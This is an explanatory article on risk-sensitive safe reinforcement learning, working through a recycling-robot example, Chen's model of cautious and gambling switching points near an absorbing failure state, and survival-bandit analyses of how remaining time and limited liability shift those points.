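# Risk-sensitive safe reinforcement learning beyond one-dimensional states and two actions

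## What are risk and safety in reinforcement learning, and what is unsolved?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Each action leads to a new situation and a numerical reward. Engineers use reinforcement learning to control robots, play games, manage investments and fine-tune language models. The usual aim is to collect as much reward as possible on average, but an agent with a high average can still cause rare disasters, some of which end the process permanently. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field concerned with limiting failure and damage, both during and after training.

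### A robot with a draining battery

A robot that collects empty cans can serve as an example. It is a simplified version of the recycling robot in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The state is the information about the present needed to predict the results of the agent's actions. Here it is just the battery charge, which is either high or low. The robot has two actions, searching for cans and returning to its dock to recharge. Its reward at each step is the number of cans it picks up.

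| Charge | Action | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | Charge stays high (probability 0.5) or drops to low (0.5) | 2 |
| Low | Search | Charge stays low (probability 0.9) | 2 |
| Low | Search | Battery goes flat (probability 0.1) | 0 |
| Either | Recharge | Charge is high at the next step | 0 |

A problem of this form, in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of what happens next, is a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, such as "search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low". The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a can collected now counts as 1 and a can collected two steps later as 0.81. A risk-neutral agent maximises the expected return and ignores how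 widely the possible returns spread around it.

The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The Bellman equation ties the Q-values of neighbouring states together:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Write V(s) for the best Q-value in state s, and suppose that the robot searches at high charge and recharges at low charge. Then V(low) = 0.9·V(high), and V(high) = 2 + 0.9·(0.5·V(high) + 0.5·V(low)), which gives V(high) ≈ 13.79 and V(low) ≈ 12.41. A single search at low charge would be worth only 0.9·(2 + 0.9·12.41) ≈ 11.86, because in the remaining tenth of cases the robot gets nothing now and nothing later. So recharging is better at low charge. At high charge searching wins, 13.79 against 12.41,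 and the supposed policy turns out to be the optimal one.

At low charge, searching brings in 1.8 cans on average in the current step, and recharging brings in none. Recharging is still the better choice because it has a higher continuation value, which is the return the agent can expect after the current step. Discounted to the present, this value is about 12.41 after a recharge and 10.06 after a search.

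The flat battery is an absorbing failure state, meaning that it ends the process and the robot cannot leave it. When the robot changes its action as its charge falls, it shows a simple form of threshold-driven risk behaviour, in which an agent switches between safer and riskier choices when some quantity crosses a value. That quantity may be the distance to failure, the remaining budget or the shortfall from a target. The value at which the preferred action changes is called the switching point.

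### Two sources of caution and recklessness

The robot's objective doesn't penalise risk. Its caution comes from the environment, and a change in the environment can remove it. In the textbook's version, somebody rescues a robot with a flat battery, at a reward of −3, and returns it to work with a full charge. With that rule in the example, searching at low charge is worth 15.70 and recharging is worth 14.84, so the robot searches at both charge levels and the switching point disappears. The immediate reward for a flat battery is lower under the rescue rule, −3 instead of 0, but the robot can keep earning rewards afterwards.

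The other source of risk behaviour is the objective. A risk-sensitive objective depends on the distribution of returns, not only on its mean. An extreme example is the worst-case criterion, which ranks policies by the lowest return they can produce, however unlikely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) illustrates it with two policies whose expected returns are 311 and 310, leaving aside a small term common to both. The first policy's return can fall to 44, while the second's never falls below 310, so the worst-case criterion chooses the second despite its slightly lower mean. A can-collecting robot that followed this criterion would recharge when its battery was low, even with rescue available, because its guaranteed return is 9.47 if it recharges and 6.47 if it searches.

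Without the rescue rule, a risk-neutral robot and a worst-case robot both go back to the dock at low charge, so an observer who sees only that cannot tell them apart. With the rule added, the observer can, because only the risk-neutral robot changes its behavior.

An experiment in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead keeps the environment fixed and varies the objective. An agent crosses a grid of 4 by 12 cells beside a cliff, with a penalty of 1 per step and 30 for a fall. Its moves fail with probability 0.02 in the row next to the cliff, 0.8 in the middle row and 0 in the top row, so the shortest route is also the most dangerous. Risk-neutral Q-learning, a method that estimates Q-values from experience without a model of the environment, favours the route along the edge. The risk-sensitive learners have a parameter that sets how much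 bad outcomes count. When this parameter is close to zero, one of them behaves much like the risk-neutral learner. As the parameter rises, the learned policies become more cautious, and this change must come from the objective because the grid stays the same.

Recklessness can also come from either the objective or the environment. Some risk-sensitive objectives reward spread in the returns. An environment can also make a risk-neutral agent gamble, as a coin example in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) shows. The agent chooses between a certain payoff of 1 and a coin flip that yields 10 or −10 with equal probability. The flip is worth 0 on average, so a risk-neutral agent should take the certain payoff. But if the agent has limited liability, its recorded loss cannot exceed its remaining budget. With 2 units left, and counting only this step, the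 flip is worth 0.5·10 − 0.5·2 = 4, so the agent flips the coin. It is still maximising an expectation, but one that leaves out part of the loss. With a large enough budget, the agent goes back to the certain payoff.

### What safe reinforcement learning adds

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores while learning, for instance with advice from a teacher. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 72 papers published between 2017 and 2022 and found no general definition of risk. Depending on the paper, risk meant randomness in the environment, the presence of error states, or a cost subject to a constraint.

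The most important distinction for behaviour near failure is between the spread of returns and the chance of failing. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, give the example of a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. The return measures the plant's yield, and they think it wrong for the same number to also account for an explosion that could kill people. They instead define risk as the probability that a policy ever reaches an error state. In their grid world, a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goal as fast as possible, so penalising variance alone would not favour the goal-seeking policy.

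Geibel and Wysotzki maximise expected return while keeping the probability of failure below a limit that the designer chooses. They object to the simpler method of giving failure a large negative reward because the designer then does not know how probable failure remains under the resulting policy. To make that probability learnable, they define a signal, separate from the reward, that is 1 when a run ends in an error state and 0 otherwise. The expected sum of this signal, without discounting, equals the probability of failure. In the can-collecting example without rescue, a policy of always searching eventually fails with probability 1, while the policy that recharges at low charge fails with probability 0.

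The general form of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process, which gives the agent a cost as well as a reward at every step. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes the goal as maximising expected return while keeping expected cumulative cost within a limit. A stricter version limits the cost's conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst given fraction of outcomes. Under one definition in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent is safe only if it never reaches an unsafe state. Geibel and Wysotzki regard that as unattainable in general, so they ask for a controllable risk rather than zero risk.

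The designer sets this kind of ceiling on the cost or failure probability of a whole policy. It differs from a switching point, which is a place in the state space where the best action changes and which can exist in a problem with no constraint.

### Networks, continuous actions and hidden states

The robot's Q-values fit in a table with four entries. If the state consisted of the robot's position on a floor of 100 by 100 cells and one of ten charge levels, the table would need 200,000 entries. If it included camera images, a table would be impractical. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that takes a description of the state and returns estimated Q-values. Training adjusts the weights to bring the two sides of the Bellman equation closer together. The network lets the agent act in states it has never encountered,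 but correcting the estimate for one state also alters the estimates for others, whereas a table entry can be changed without affecting the rest. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists as a common pitfall the assumption that convergence results for tables carry over to neural networks.

A continuous action is chosen from a range. The robot might set its speed anywhere between zero and its top speed, with faster searching finding more cans but draining more charge. The maximum in the Bellman equation is then taken over infinitely many actions, and many methods avoid that search by training a second network to output the action directly. Continuous actions can also change how an agent responds to risk. An agent with one safe and one risky action can only switch between them, while an agent that controls its speed may slow down gradually as its battery drains, so there may be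 no single charge at which its behaviour changes.

*Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) defines partial observability as the agent receiving only noisy or incomplete information about the true state. The ordinary Markov decision process is the special case in which the observation reveals the environment's hidden state (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Suppose the robot's charge gauge fails for one step. The robot can still form a belief, which is a probability distribution over the charge levels given what it has seen and done so far. From the Q-values above, searching is worth 13.79 if the charge is high and 11.86 if it is low, while recharging is worth 12.41 either way. The robot should therefore recharge once the probability of low charge exceeds about 0.71. There is still a switching point, but it is now in the robot's belief about the charge, so two robots with equally full batteries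 may act differently if their beliefs differ.

### What remains open

*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) gives the most explicit recent account of how an agent switches between caution and risk-seeking near failure. Chen's agent is risk-neutral, and the absorbing failure state alone makes it cautious near failure in some settings and risk-seeking in others. The model has one state variable, a safe action and a risky one, known transition probabilities and a single failure boundary. Chen found the same pattern in a tabular Q-learning agent trained without access to those probabilities. Chen leaves higher dimensions, continuous actions, partial observability and deep reinforcement learning to future work.

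Methods for handling risk in these settings already exist. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, train agents on high-dimensional continuous control tasks with an objective in which one parameter sets the attitude to risk, from averse through neutral to seeking. *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026) applies a risk-averse objective to a robot that incurs a larger penalty for moving when it carries more. The resulting policy makes fewer long trips with a full load but a few extra stops at a transmission point. Hidden states have had less attention. *Reinforcement Learning under State and Outcome Uncertainty* (2026) describes work on the full distribution of returns under hidden states as sparse, and presents its own method as a first step towards risk-sensitive control. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*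 (2026) goes further towards a working controller. It replaces the belief about the hidden state with a compact summary of the agent's history, and uses an estimate of near-term hazard to decide how pessimistically to score each action.

None of this work settles whether a risk-neutral agent still has a switching point like the one in Chen's model, or whether training finds it, once the state has many dimensions, the actions are continuous, the distance to failure is uncertain or a network replaces the table. Most of these methods change the objective, so any caution they produce may come from that change rather than from the failure state. Where thresholds do appear, people set them. The risk-gating method has threshold parameters that its designers calibrate by hand, and the robot study includes a comparison policy with one fixed cut-off, tuned on a single instance of the problem. That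 policy gave up a good deal of average performance without a matching reduction in the worst outcomes, which suggests that a cut-off chosen from outside is a poor substitute for one that follows from the problem itself. In Chen's model, the switching point follows from the Bellman equation and the position of the failure boundary.

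## Why does an agent indifferent to risk change its behaviour near failure?

The can-collecting robot had two charge levels, so its switching point could only lie between them. Chen's model has a long line of states, and it shows where along that line the agent switches and what determines that point.

### A line of states with failure at one end

The state S is a whole number that could stand for money, energy or any other reserve. The agent fails when S reaches 0 or less, and failure has a fixed value F, which is zero or negative. Until then the agent chooses between two actions at every step. The safe action changes S by a known amount m. The risky action adds w with probability p and otherwise subtracts ℓ. The reward is the size of the change, so a loss of 30 costs 30 whether the agent has 500 units or 10. The best achievable expected return from state S satisfies the Bellman equation

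V(S) = max { m + γ·V(S + m),  p·[w + γ·V(S + w)] + (1 − p)·[−ℓ + γ·V(S − ℓ)] }

where V(S) = F for every S at or below 0. The first expression is the value of playing safe and the second is the value of gambling. Neither contains a penalty for spread.

Chen compares two regimes. In growth both actions improve the state on average and the risky one improves it more, while in decline both worsen it and the risky one worsens it more. The main examples, both with a discount factor of 0.95, are these:

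| | Growth | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | +1 | −16 |
| Risky action, win | +24 (probability 0.65) | +30 (probability 0.40) |
| Risky action, loss | −30 (probability 0.35) | −50 (probability 0.60) |
| Average of the risky action | +5.1 | −18 |
| Failure value F | −100 | −100,000 |
| Better action over one step | Risky | Safe |
| Best action near failure | Safe, in states 1 to 30 | Risky, in states 1 to 16 |

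An agent that compared only immediate rewards would gamble everywhere in the growth example and play safe everywhere in the decline example. The optimal policy makes the same choices far from failure but the opposite choices near it.

### Growth: caution within reach of one loss

In the growth example, solving the Bellman equation gives V(31) ≈ 60.7 and V(54) ≈ 73.9. At state 30, playing safe is therefore worth 1 + 0.95·60.7 ≈ 58.7, while gambling is worth only 5.1 + 0.95·(0.65·73.9 − 0.35·100) ≈ 17.5, because a loss takes the agent to state 0. At state 31, the same loss takes it to state 1, where the process continues and V(1) ≈ 28.7, so gambling is worth 60.7 and playing safe 59.3. The gamble's average reward is 5.1 in both states, but the best action changes because the value of what follows a loss rises from −100 to 28.7.

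The cautious zone is thus exactly as wide as one loss. The agent never fails under this policy, because a loss from state 31 or above leaves it with at least 1 unit, and it then climbs back one unit at a time until it can gamble again without risking failure. This makes progress slower, since the climb from state 1 to state 31 takes 30 steps that earn 1 each instead of an average of 5.1.

The slow climb also explains why the value function is S-shaped. In the cautious zone, V(S) = 20 + 40.7·0.95^(31 − S), where 20 is the value of collecting 1 per step for ever and the second term is the extra value of reaching the gambling zone. That extra value is discounted once per step of the climb, so the curve steepens towards state 31. Moving from state 1 to 2 adds about 0.5, and from 30 to 31 about 2.0. Above 31 the curve flattens, rising by about 0.7 per state between 31 and 37 and eventually approaching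 102, the value of gambling for ever with no failure state (5.1/0.05). Chen also finds small ripples at multiples of 30, where the number of consecutive losses needed to reach failure goes up by one. Each ripple is about 0.53 times as large as the one before.

Economists usually read a curve that bends upwards as a sign of appetite for risk, and in one sense this holds here. At state 15, the agent should accept an extra one-off gamble with equal chances of gaining or losing 5 units, because the average of V(10) and V(20) is about 38.5, while V(15) is about 37.9. In the same zone, the agent is cautious about a gamble large enough to end the process. The curvature of the value function alone therefore doesn't show which action the agent will choose.

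### Decline: gambling to postpone failure

In the decline example, the safe action leads straight to failure from any of the 16 nearest states. The gamble fails with probability 0.6 and moves the agent 30 states up with probability 0.4. Its average immediate reward is 2 lower, −18 instead of −16. Gambling is therefore better whenever 0.95·0.4·[V(S + 30) − F] is greater than 2, which means the value of being 30 states higher must exceed the failure value F by more than about 5.3. With a failure value of −100,000, this condition is easily met. At state 16, gambling is worth about −86,800, compared with −95,016 for the safe action.

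Both actions lower the state on average, so the agent eventually fails under any policy. But postponing a cost of 100,000 by one step reduces its present value by 5,000, and near failure, only a winning gamble can provide that delay. Chen calls this the hail Mary effect, after the desperate long pass in American football. At state 17, the safe action is better by roughly 2,800 because it takes the agent to state 1, where it can still gamble on the next step. The switching point is therefore 16, the size of the safe action's loss, whereas in growth it is the size of the risky action's loss.

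The value function in decline looks like a staircase. Above state 16 the agent plays safe, so V(S) = −16 + 0.95·V(S − 16). Each block of 16 states therefore repeats the pattern of the block below at 0.95 times the height, and the staircase flattens with distance from failure. The value rises sharply just above each multiple of 16, where the agent gains one more safe step before it must gamble, and then stays almost level. Unlike the value function in growth, it has no section that bends upward, because the agent is not climbing slowly towards a more rewarding zone.

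Chen solved the model for 495 sets of parameters. In all 69 decline settings, the agent gambled in the states nearest failure.

### How much more a loss lowers the value than a win raises it

In prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose under risk, losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as gains of the same size. Chen defines a comparable ratio for the agent, called the loss sensitivity:

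λ(S) = [V(S) − V(S − ℓ)] / [V(S + w) − V(S)]

In growth, the ratio of the fall in value after a loss to the rise in value after a win peaks near the switching point and settles at a constant far from failure. The constant has an exact formula, which takes four steps to derive.

Far from failure the agent always gambles, and V(S) approaches V∞, the value of gambling for ever with no failure state. Let u(S) = V∞ − V(S) be the shortfall that the failure state causes. Subtracting the Bellman equation from the corresponding equation for V∞ removes the rewards and leaves

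u(S) = γ·[p·u(S + w) + (1 − p)·u(S − ℓ)]

Next, suppose that the shortfall shrinks by a constant factor with each unit of distance. Write z for the factor by which it shrinks over a distance w, and r for the ratio ℓ/w. Then a win multiplies the shortfall by z and a loss multiplies it by z^−r, so the equation becomes

γ·[p·z + (1 − p)·z^−r] = 1

The left side grows without limit as z approaches 0, equals γ when z is 1, and bends upwards throughout, so exactly one solution lies between 0 and 1. Finally, rewriting λ(S) in terms of shortfalls gives [u(S − ℓ) − u(S)] / [u(S) − u(S + w)]. The common factor u(S) cancels, and the result is

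λ = (z^−r − 1) / (1 − z)

In the growth example r is 1.25, z is about 0.60 and λ is about 2.23.

When a win and a loss have the same size, r = 1 and the formula reduces to λ = 1/z. With p = 0.65 and γ = 0.95, the equation for z becomes 0.6175z² − z + 0.3325 = 0. Its solution below 1 is z ≈ 0.467, so λ ≈ 2.14. A loss therefore lowers the value of the agent's position by more than twice as much as a win of the same size raises it, even though the agent weighs the two equally.

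For equal payoffs, z is the average of γ^T if the agent keeps gambling, where T is the number of steps until it is first one loss below its starting point. Runs that never fall that far count as 0. Without discounting, z would be the probability of ever falling that far, 0.35/0.65 ≈ 0.54. Dutta (1991), in *Bankruptcy and Expected Utility Maximization*, proved a similar relation for an agent whose wealth fluctuates continuously. The value of one more unit of wealth equals its value at the edge of bankruptcy multiplied by the average discount factor at the time of bankruptcy. An extra unit matters because it delays ruin, and it matters less when ruin is likely to be far off.

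Chen uses equal payoffs to separate the effect of the failure state from the effect of losses being larger than wins. When losses are twice the size of wins, the difference in size accounts for a median of 13.9%, and at most 26.5%, of the ratio's excess over 1. The rest is already present with equal payoffs. The failure state had a larger effect than the difference in size in all 48 combinations of win probability, discount factor and payoff ratio that Chen compared.

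The win probability p affects the ratio λ most. With equal payoffs and a discount factor of 0.95, λ is 1.55 at p = 0.55 and 4.34 at p = 0.80. At this discount factor, the formula gives a limit of about 1.38 as p approaches 0.5, whereas Chen writes that the ratio falls towards 1. That happens only if the discount factor also approaches 1.

A ratio above 1 does not show that the agent is cautious, because the ratio compares slopes of the value function and leaves out immediate rewards. At around state 300 in the growth example, a loss lowers the continuation value by about 0.13 and a win raises it by about 0.06, giving a ratio of 2.23. The agent still gambles because these amounts are tiny beside the gamble's average advantage of 4.1 in immediate reward. Chen warns against treating the ratio as an estimate of the psychological quantity in prospect theory. The two differ more than their similar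 values suggest, since people who weigh losses at 2.25 would turn down many favourable gambles that this agent accepts.

### What the failure penalty changes

Chen varied the failure value in 12 of the settings and found no effect on the far-field ratio. The derivation explains this result, since a different penalty can change the overall size of the shortfall, but that size cancels when one difference is divided by another. In the growth example, the agent never fails and so never incurs the penalty. Lowering F from −100 to −1,000,000 would leave its policy and its whole value function above 0 unchanged.

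The penalty affects whether the agent switches at all. With a failure value of F = 0 in the growth example, gambling at state 1 would be worth about 36 and playing safe about 29, so the agent would gamble there. A loss would end the process, but playing safe would mean a climb of 30 steps. The agent plays safe in all 30 states only if F is below about −32.

The decline example needs a much heavier penalty. An agent that lost 16 at every step forever would have a return of −16/0.05 = −320. If the penalty for failure were smaller than 320, failing early would be better than continuing to decline, and the agent would have no reason to gamble for more time. The agent gambles in the states nearest failure only when F is below roughly −360, and Chen's value of −100,000 is far below that. So the reversal in decline requires a failure worse than continued decline, which is true of many disasters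 but not of every way a process can end.

Earlier work on bankruptcy also found that behaviour near failure depends on what happens at failure. *Firm Behaviour under the Threat of Liquidation* (Milne and Robertson, 1994) models a firm that maximises its expected discounted dividends and loses all future income if its cash runs out. Its cash fluctuates continuously, so it cannot jump past the limit. Under these assumptions, the firm is most averse to risk when it is closest to liquidation, and it reduces its output there because higher output makes its income more uncertain.

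Large, sudden shocks change this result. Milne and Robertson consider a shock with a symmetric distribution centred on the liquidation point. Widening the distribution makes the worst outcomes worse, but the firm is already liquidated in those cases and loses nothing more. The best outcomes improve, so the firm prefers the wider distribution. For the same reason, a firm close to liquidation may not want to insure against a fire that it would not survive anyway.

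*Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) turned this observation into an exact condition. At the start, the agent chooses what fraction of its wealth to risk, and the process stops with a fixed residual value if wealth falls to a limit. If wealth moves continuously and the limit is within reach, the agent always risks less than it would without the limit. It can risk more only if a single loss can take it so far past the limit that the residual value exceeds what it would otherwise have had left. In one of the paper's cases, the limit is 100, the residual value is 90, and a loss takes the agent from 105 to about 82. The agent then ends with 90 instead of 82, which resembles limited liability.

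Zhang and colleagues' agent maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth, so it isn't risk-neutral in the sense used here. The result still supports Chen's mechanism, because the agent's choice changes with its distance from the limit while its objective stays the same. It also shows that a failure state can make an agent take more or less risk, depending on the size of the steps and the value that remains after failure.

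### Noise and learning

Chen's formula matches the simulated ratios from 343 growth settings with an R² of 0.999 and a median error of 0.14%. Since the formula and the simulations solve the same equation, this mainly confirms that the algebra and the computation are right. The tests with noise are more informative, because the formula's assumptions no longer hold exactly. Chen added noise to the state that follows an action, using three distributions: a bell-shaped one, one with more extreme values and one that leans to one side. The noise had a standard deviation of up to half the size of a loss. Noise on the safe action changed the far-field ratio by at most 0.41%. Noise on the risky action, or on both, lowered it by at most 9.6%. The cautious and gambling zones remained at every noise level.

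All these calculations use the true probabilities. To see whether an agent could find the same policy by trial and error, Chen trained a tabular Q-learning agent for 500,000 episodes of up to 2,000 steps each, on states up to 1,000. The agent acted at random half the time and otherwise took the action with the higher estimated value. The correlation between the learned and exact values was 0.98 in growth and 1.00 in decline, and both the cautious zone and the gambling zone appeared. Correlation is a loose test of a switching point because it measures whether the two sets of values rise and fall together, and it can stay high when the learned switch is several states away from the true one. Chen presents the experiment as a qualitative reproduction.

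Two features of the training made the task easier. The first is that every episode began in a state drawn uniformly at random, so the agent started about 500 times in each state, including those right next to failure. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) describes a related condition, exploring starts, under which every state-action pair has some chance of beginning an episode. The paper also shows that this condition doesn't guarantee a start from every pair. If the chance of starting from a given pair shrinks fast enough during training, there is a 50% probability that no episode ever starts there.

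Without random starts, a learner in the growth example would rarely see the 30 states in which the best action changes, because an agent that starts at state 500 and always gambles has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever failing. To start a robot or a trading program near failure hundreds of times, a company would have to use a simulator or accept many failures with real equipment or real money.

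The second feature is optimistic initial values. Chen set every entry in the table to 102 in growth and −320 in decline, at or above anything the agent could achieve. An untried action then looks better than one that has already given disappointing results, so the agent keeps trying both. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) gives a minimal example of what can go wrong without optimistic values. In a single state, one action gives a reward of 0.1 and another gives 1, and both estimates start at 0. An agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate has a 0.5 probability of picking the worse one first, after which it never tries the better one.

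Random actions prevent this kind of permanent error, but learning from them can be very slow. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) analyses a problem in which the agent must take a particular sequence of actions to reach its goal. A learner that occasionally acts at random needs an amount of experience that grows polynomially with episode length if its initial values are optimistic, and exponentially if they are pessimistic. Chen's experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn the switch when it gets ample experience near failure and keeps exploring, but not how often an agent would find the switch under ordinary training.

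### Similar behaviour with other causes

Decades ago, biologists proposed a reversal like Chen's. Under the energy budget rule, an animal should avoid risk if it finds enough food on average to meet its needs, and seek risk otherwise. A small bird that will starve overnight on its expected intake has little to lose from a variable food source. The choice depends on average gains, much as it does in Chen's model. However, *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* describes an extensive literature on animals that offers the rule only weak support.

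Evidence from people is somewhat more favourable. In *Foraging in a non-foraging task*, Mochizuki, Harasawa and colleagues (2024) asked participants to choose repeatedly between a certain 10 points and a gamble. Participants accepted the same gambles more often when the odds of the surrounding gambles were poor than when they were good. That fits the energy budget rule, but the choices were independent and nobody could be ruined. Mochizuki and colleagues also note a simpler, intuitive explanation, that a 50% chance looks attractive when the typical chance is 40% and unattractive when it is 60%.

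de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, looked for a switch in survey answers from 472 adults in France and the United Kingdom. Their model predicts that people just above the level of their basic needs avoid risk and that people below it take more. As people's own sense of security fell, their willingness to take hypothetical gambles first decreased and then increased, as the model predicts. The pattern did not appear when the researchers measured resources by income relative to unavoidable costs.

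These findings can't confirm Chen's mechanism, because competing explanations predict similar behaviour. De Courson and colleagues place the threshold in the utility function, which is steep around the level of basic needs and flat below it. In Chen's model, the rewards are linear and the switch comes from the continuation values. Chen claims only that an absorbing failure state is sufficient to produce such behaviour, not that it is the cause in any particular case. A direct test would require changing the environment's average trend from growth to decline while keeping the agent and its objective the same.

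## How do the time left and the share of losses borne move the switching point?

Chen's agent has no last step and bears the full loss that ruins it, but other agents have a deadline, and some never bear their losses in full. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues analyse such agents in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. These agents are risk-neutral too, but when their budget is low, they tend to gamble if little time is left and play safe if there is plenty.

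### A budget that stops at zero

The model is a survival bandit. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent chooses repeatedly among actions whose random payoffs always follow the same probabilities. In a survival bandit the payoffs also change the agent's budget, and play ends when the budget runs out. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama formalised the idea in *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022). In their version, a ruined agent's total reward can fall below minus its starting budget, so a loss counts in full even if the agent can't cover it. Jarne Ornia and colleagues cut the loss off at the budget instead:

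b′ = b + max(−b, R)

where b is the budget before the round, b′ the budget after it and R the payoff. An agent that has 1 dollar and loses 10 ends up with 0 and records a loss of 1. It maximises the expected sum of these clipped rewards over a fixed number of rounds, without discounting. The value of having budget b at round t is then the sum of two terms:

v_t(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′ | b)·v_{t+1}(b′)

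where the sum runs over positive values of b′. The first is the limited-liability term, which favours gambling. The second is the survival term, which favours caution because only an agent that is still playing can collect later rewards. The number of rounds left affects only the survival term.

### A game with two coins

The earlier one-step coin example becomes a game if the agent starts with 1 dollar and chooses in every round between a sure dollar (the safe coin) and a flip that wins or loses 10 dollars (the risky coin). Backward induction solves the game from the last round to the first.

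In the last round, an agent with a budget b of up to 10 dollars ends with b + 1 if it plays safe and with (b + 10)/2 on average if it flips, so flipping is better below 8 dollars. An agent with 11 dollars and two rounds left ends with 13 if it plays safe twice. If it flips first and wins, it has 21 dollars and then plays safe to end with 22. If it loses, it has 1 dollar, and flipping again leaves it with 5.50 on average. Flipping first therefore gives (22 + 5.50)/2 = 13.75 on average, which is more than 13.

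With three rounds left and 1 dollar, the risky coin leads to either 11 dollars or nothing, for an expected final wealth of 13.75/2 = 6.875 dollars. The safe coin leads to 2 dollars with two rounds left, for an expected final wealth of 6.50 dollars, so the agent picks the risky coin.

With ten rounds left, a win on the first flip gives the agent 11 dollars and nine more rounds. The best it can then do is take nine sure dollars, so the flip is worth 20/2 = 10 dollars, while playing safe throughout gives 11. The paper prints a language model's derivation in which the safe coin is also better, but the expected gain from the risky coin is 4.50 dollars because the derivation counts the full loss of 10 dollars. With clipping, the risky coin gains 9 dollars and the safe coin 10, so the margin is 1 dollar, much narrower than in the printed derivation.

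The two terms of the value equation show what the extra rounds change:

| Rounds left | First choice | Limited-liability term | Survival term | Expected final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Risky | 4.50 | 1.375 | 6.875 |
| 3 | Safe | 1.00 | 4.50 | 6.50 |
| 10 | Risky | 4.50 | 4.50 | 10 |
| 10 | Safe | 1.00 | 9.00 | 11 |

In both games, the limited-liability term favours the risky coin by 3.50. The survival term favours the safe coin by 3.125 over three rounds and by 4.50 over ten, and this increase is enough to switch the choice from the risky coin to the safe one.

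The same calculation for every whole-dollar budget gives a less tidy picture than a single switching point:

| Rounds left | Risky coin strictly better | Both equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–7 dollars | 8 |
| 2 | 11–13 | 1–7 and 14 |
| 3 | 1–3 | 4–6 and 11–13 |
| 4 | 11–12 | 1–5 |
| 5 | 1–2 | 3–4 and 11 |
| 6 | Never | 1–3 |
| 7 | Never | 1–2 |
| 8 | Never | 1 |
| 9 or more | Never | Never |

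Many of the ties arise because a lost flip ends the game whether it comes before or after the sure dollar, so the order doesn't matter. The separate zone from 11 to 13 dollars exists because a loss there leaves the agent with only a few dollars, and it can then flip again with little to lose. At 8 to 10 dollars, a loss would end the game, and the agent has too much to lose. With two rounds left, the agent therefore moves from indifference to caution, then to gambling, and back to caution as its wealth rises, which shows that limited liability can produce several switching points even with one state variable and two actions.

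### General conditions for caution and gambling

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also prove conditions that apply beyond this game. These are sufficient but not necessary, so an agent may behave the same way even when they don't hold.

An agent with a large enough budget takes the action with the highest average payoff, and the budget it needs to do so shrinks as fewer rounds remain. The proof uses a budget that would not run out even if the agent took the worst loss in every remaining round. With three rounds of the coin game left, that budget is more than 30 dollars, but the agent already prefers the sure dollar at any budget of 14 dollars or more.

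The condition for short-term caution concerns the action most likely to keep the agent in play for one more round. Let β be the smallest amount by which this action raises the probability of survival at low budgets, and ε the largest immediate reward that it gives up. Let v_max and v_min be the highest and lowest future values among the budgets that still allow play. The agent chooses the safer action at low budgets if

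β ≥ (ε + v_max − v_min) / v_max

A long horizon makes this condition easier to satisfy because the best future value grows with every extra round, while the immediate sacrifice stays the same and the gap between rich and poor agents usually grows more slowly. In the coin game, β is 0.5 and ε is 3.50. With nine rounds left, v_max is 8.75 and v_min is 8, so the right-hand side is about 0.49 and the condition holds. With eight rounds left, the right-hand side is about 0.55 and the condition fails. Nine rounds is also the point at which the agent with 1 dollar begins to strictly prefer the safe coin.

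Ruin costs the agent exactly the budget it has now, however it happens. The action that gives the agent the best chance of surviving to the end of the game is therefore optimal if the gain in that chance, multiplied by the budget, is at least the expected return the agent gives up in the runs where it survives. For an agent with 1 dollar, avoiding ruin in itself saves at most 1 dollar, so most of the case for caution has to come from what the agent can earn later.

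The result on gambling applies when the budget is so small that any loss ends the game. It ranks actions by their upside, which is the average payoff with losses counted as zero. The agent takes the action with the largest upside if that upside exceeds every other action's by at least the current budget plus the future value put at risk. In the last round there is no future value, so the difference only has to match the budget. The risky coin has an upside of 5 and the safe coin 1, so the agent is guaranteed to gamble at budgets up to 4 dollars. The true switching point is 8 dollars, twice as high, because the condition counts the whole budget as lost, while a flip of the risky coin loses it only half the time.

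### Three answers, then ten actions

In another of the paper's examples, an AI assistant's budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user leaves when it reaches zero. The assistant has three actions:

| Answer | Possible payoffs | Average payoff | Average with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (probability 0.90) or −20 (0.10) | 7 | 8 |
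| Extreme, very detailed answer | +10 (0.95) or −100 (0.05) | 4.5 | 9 |

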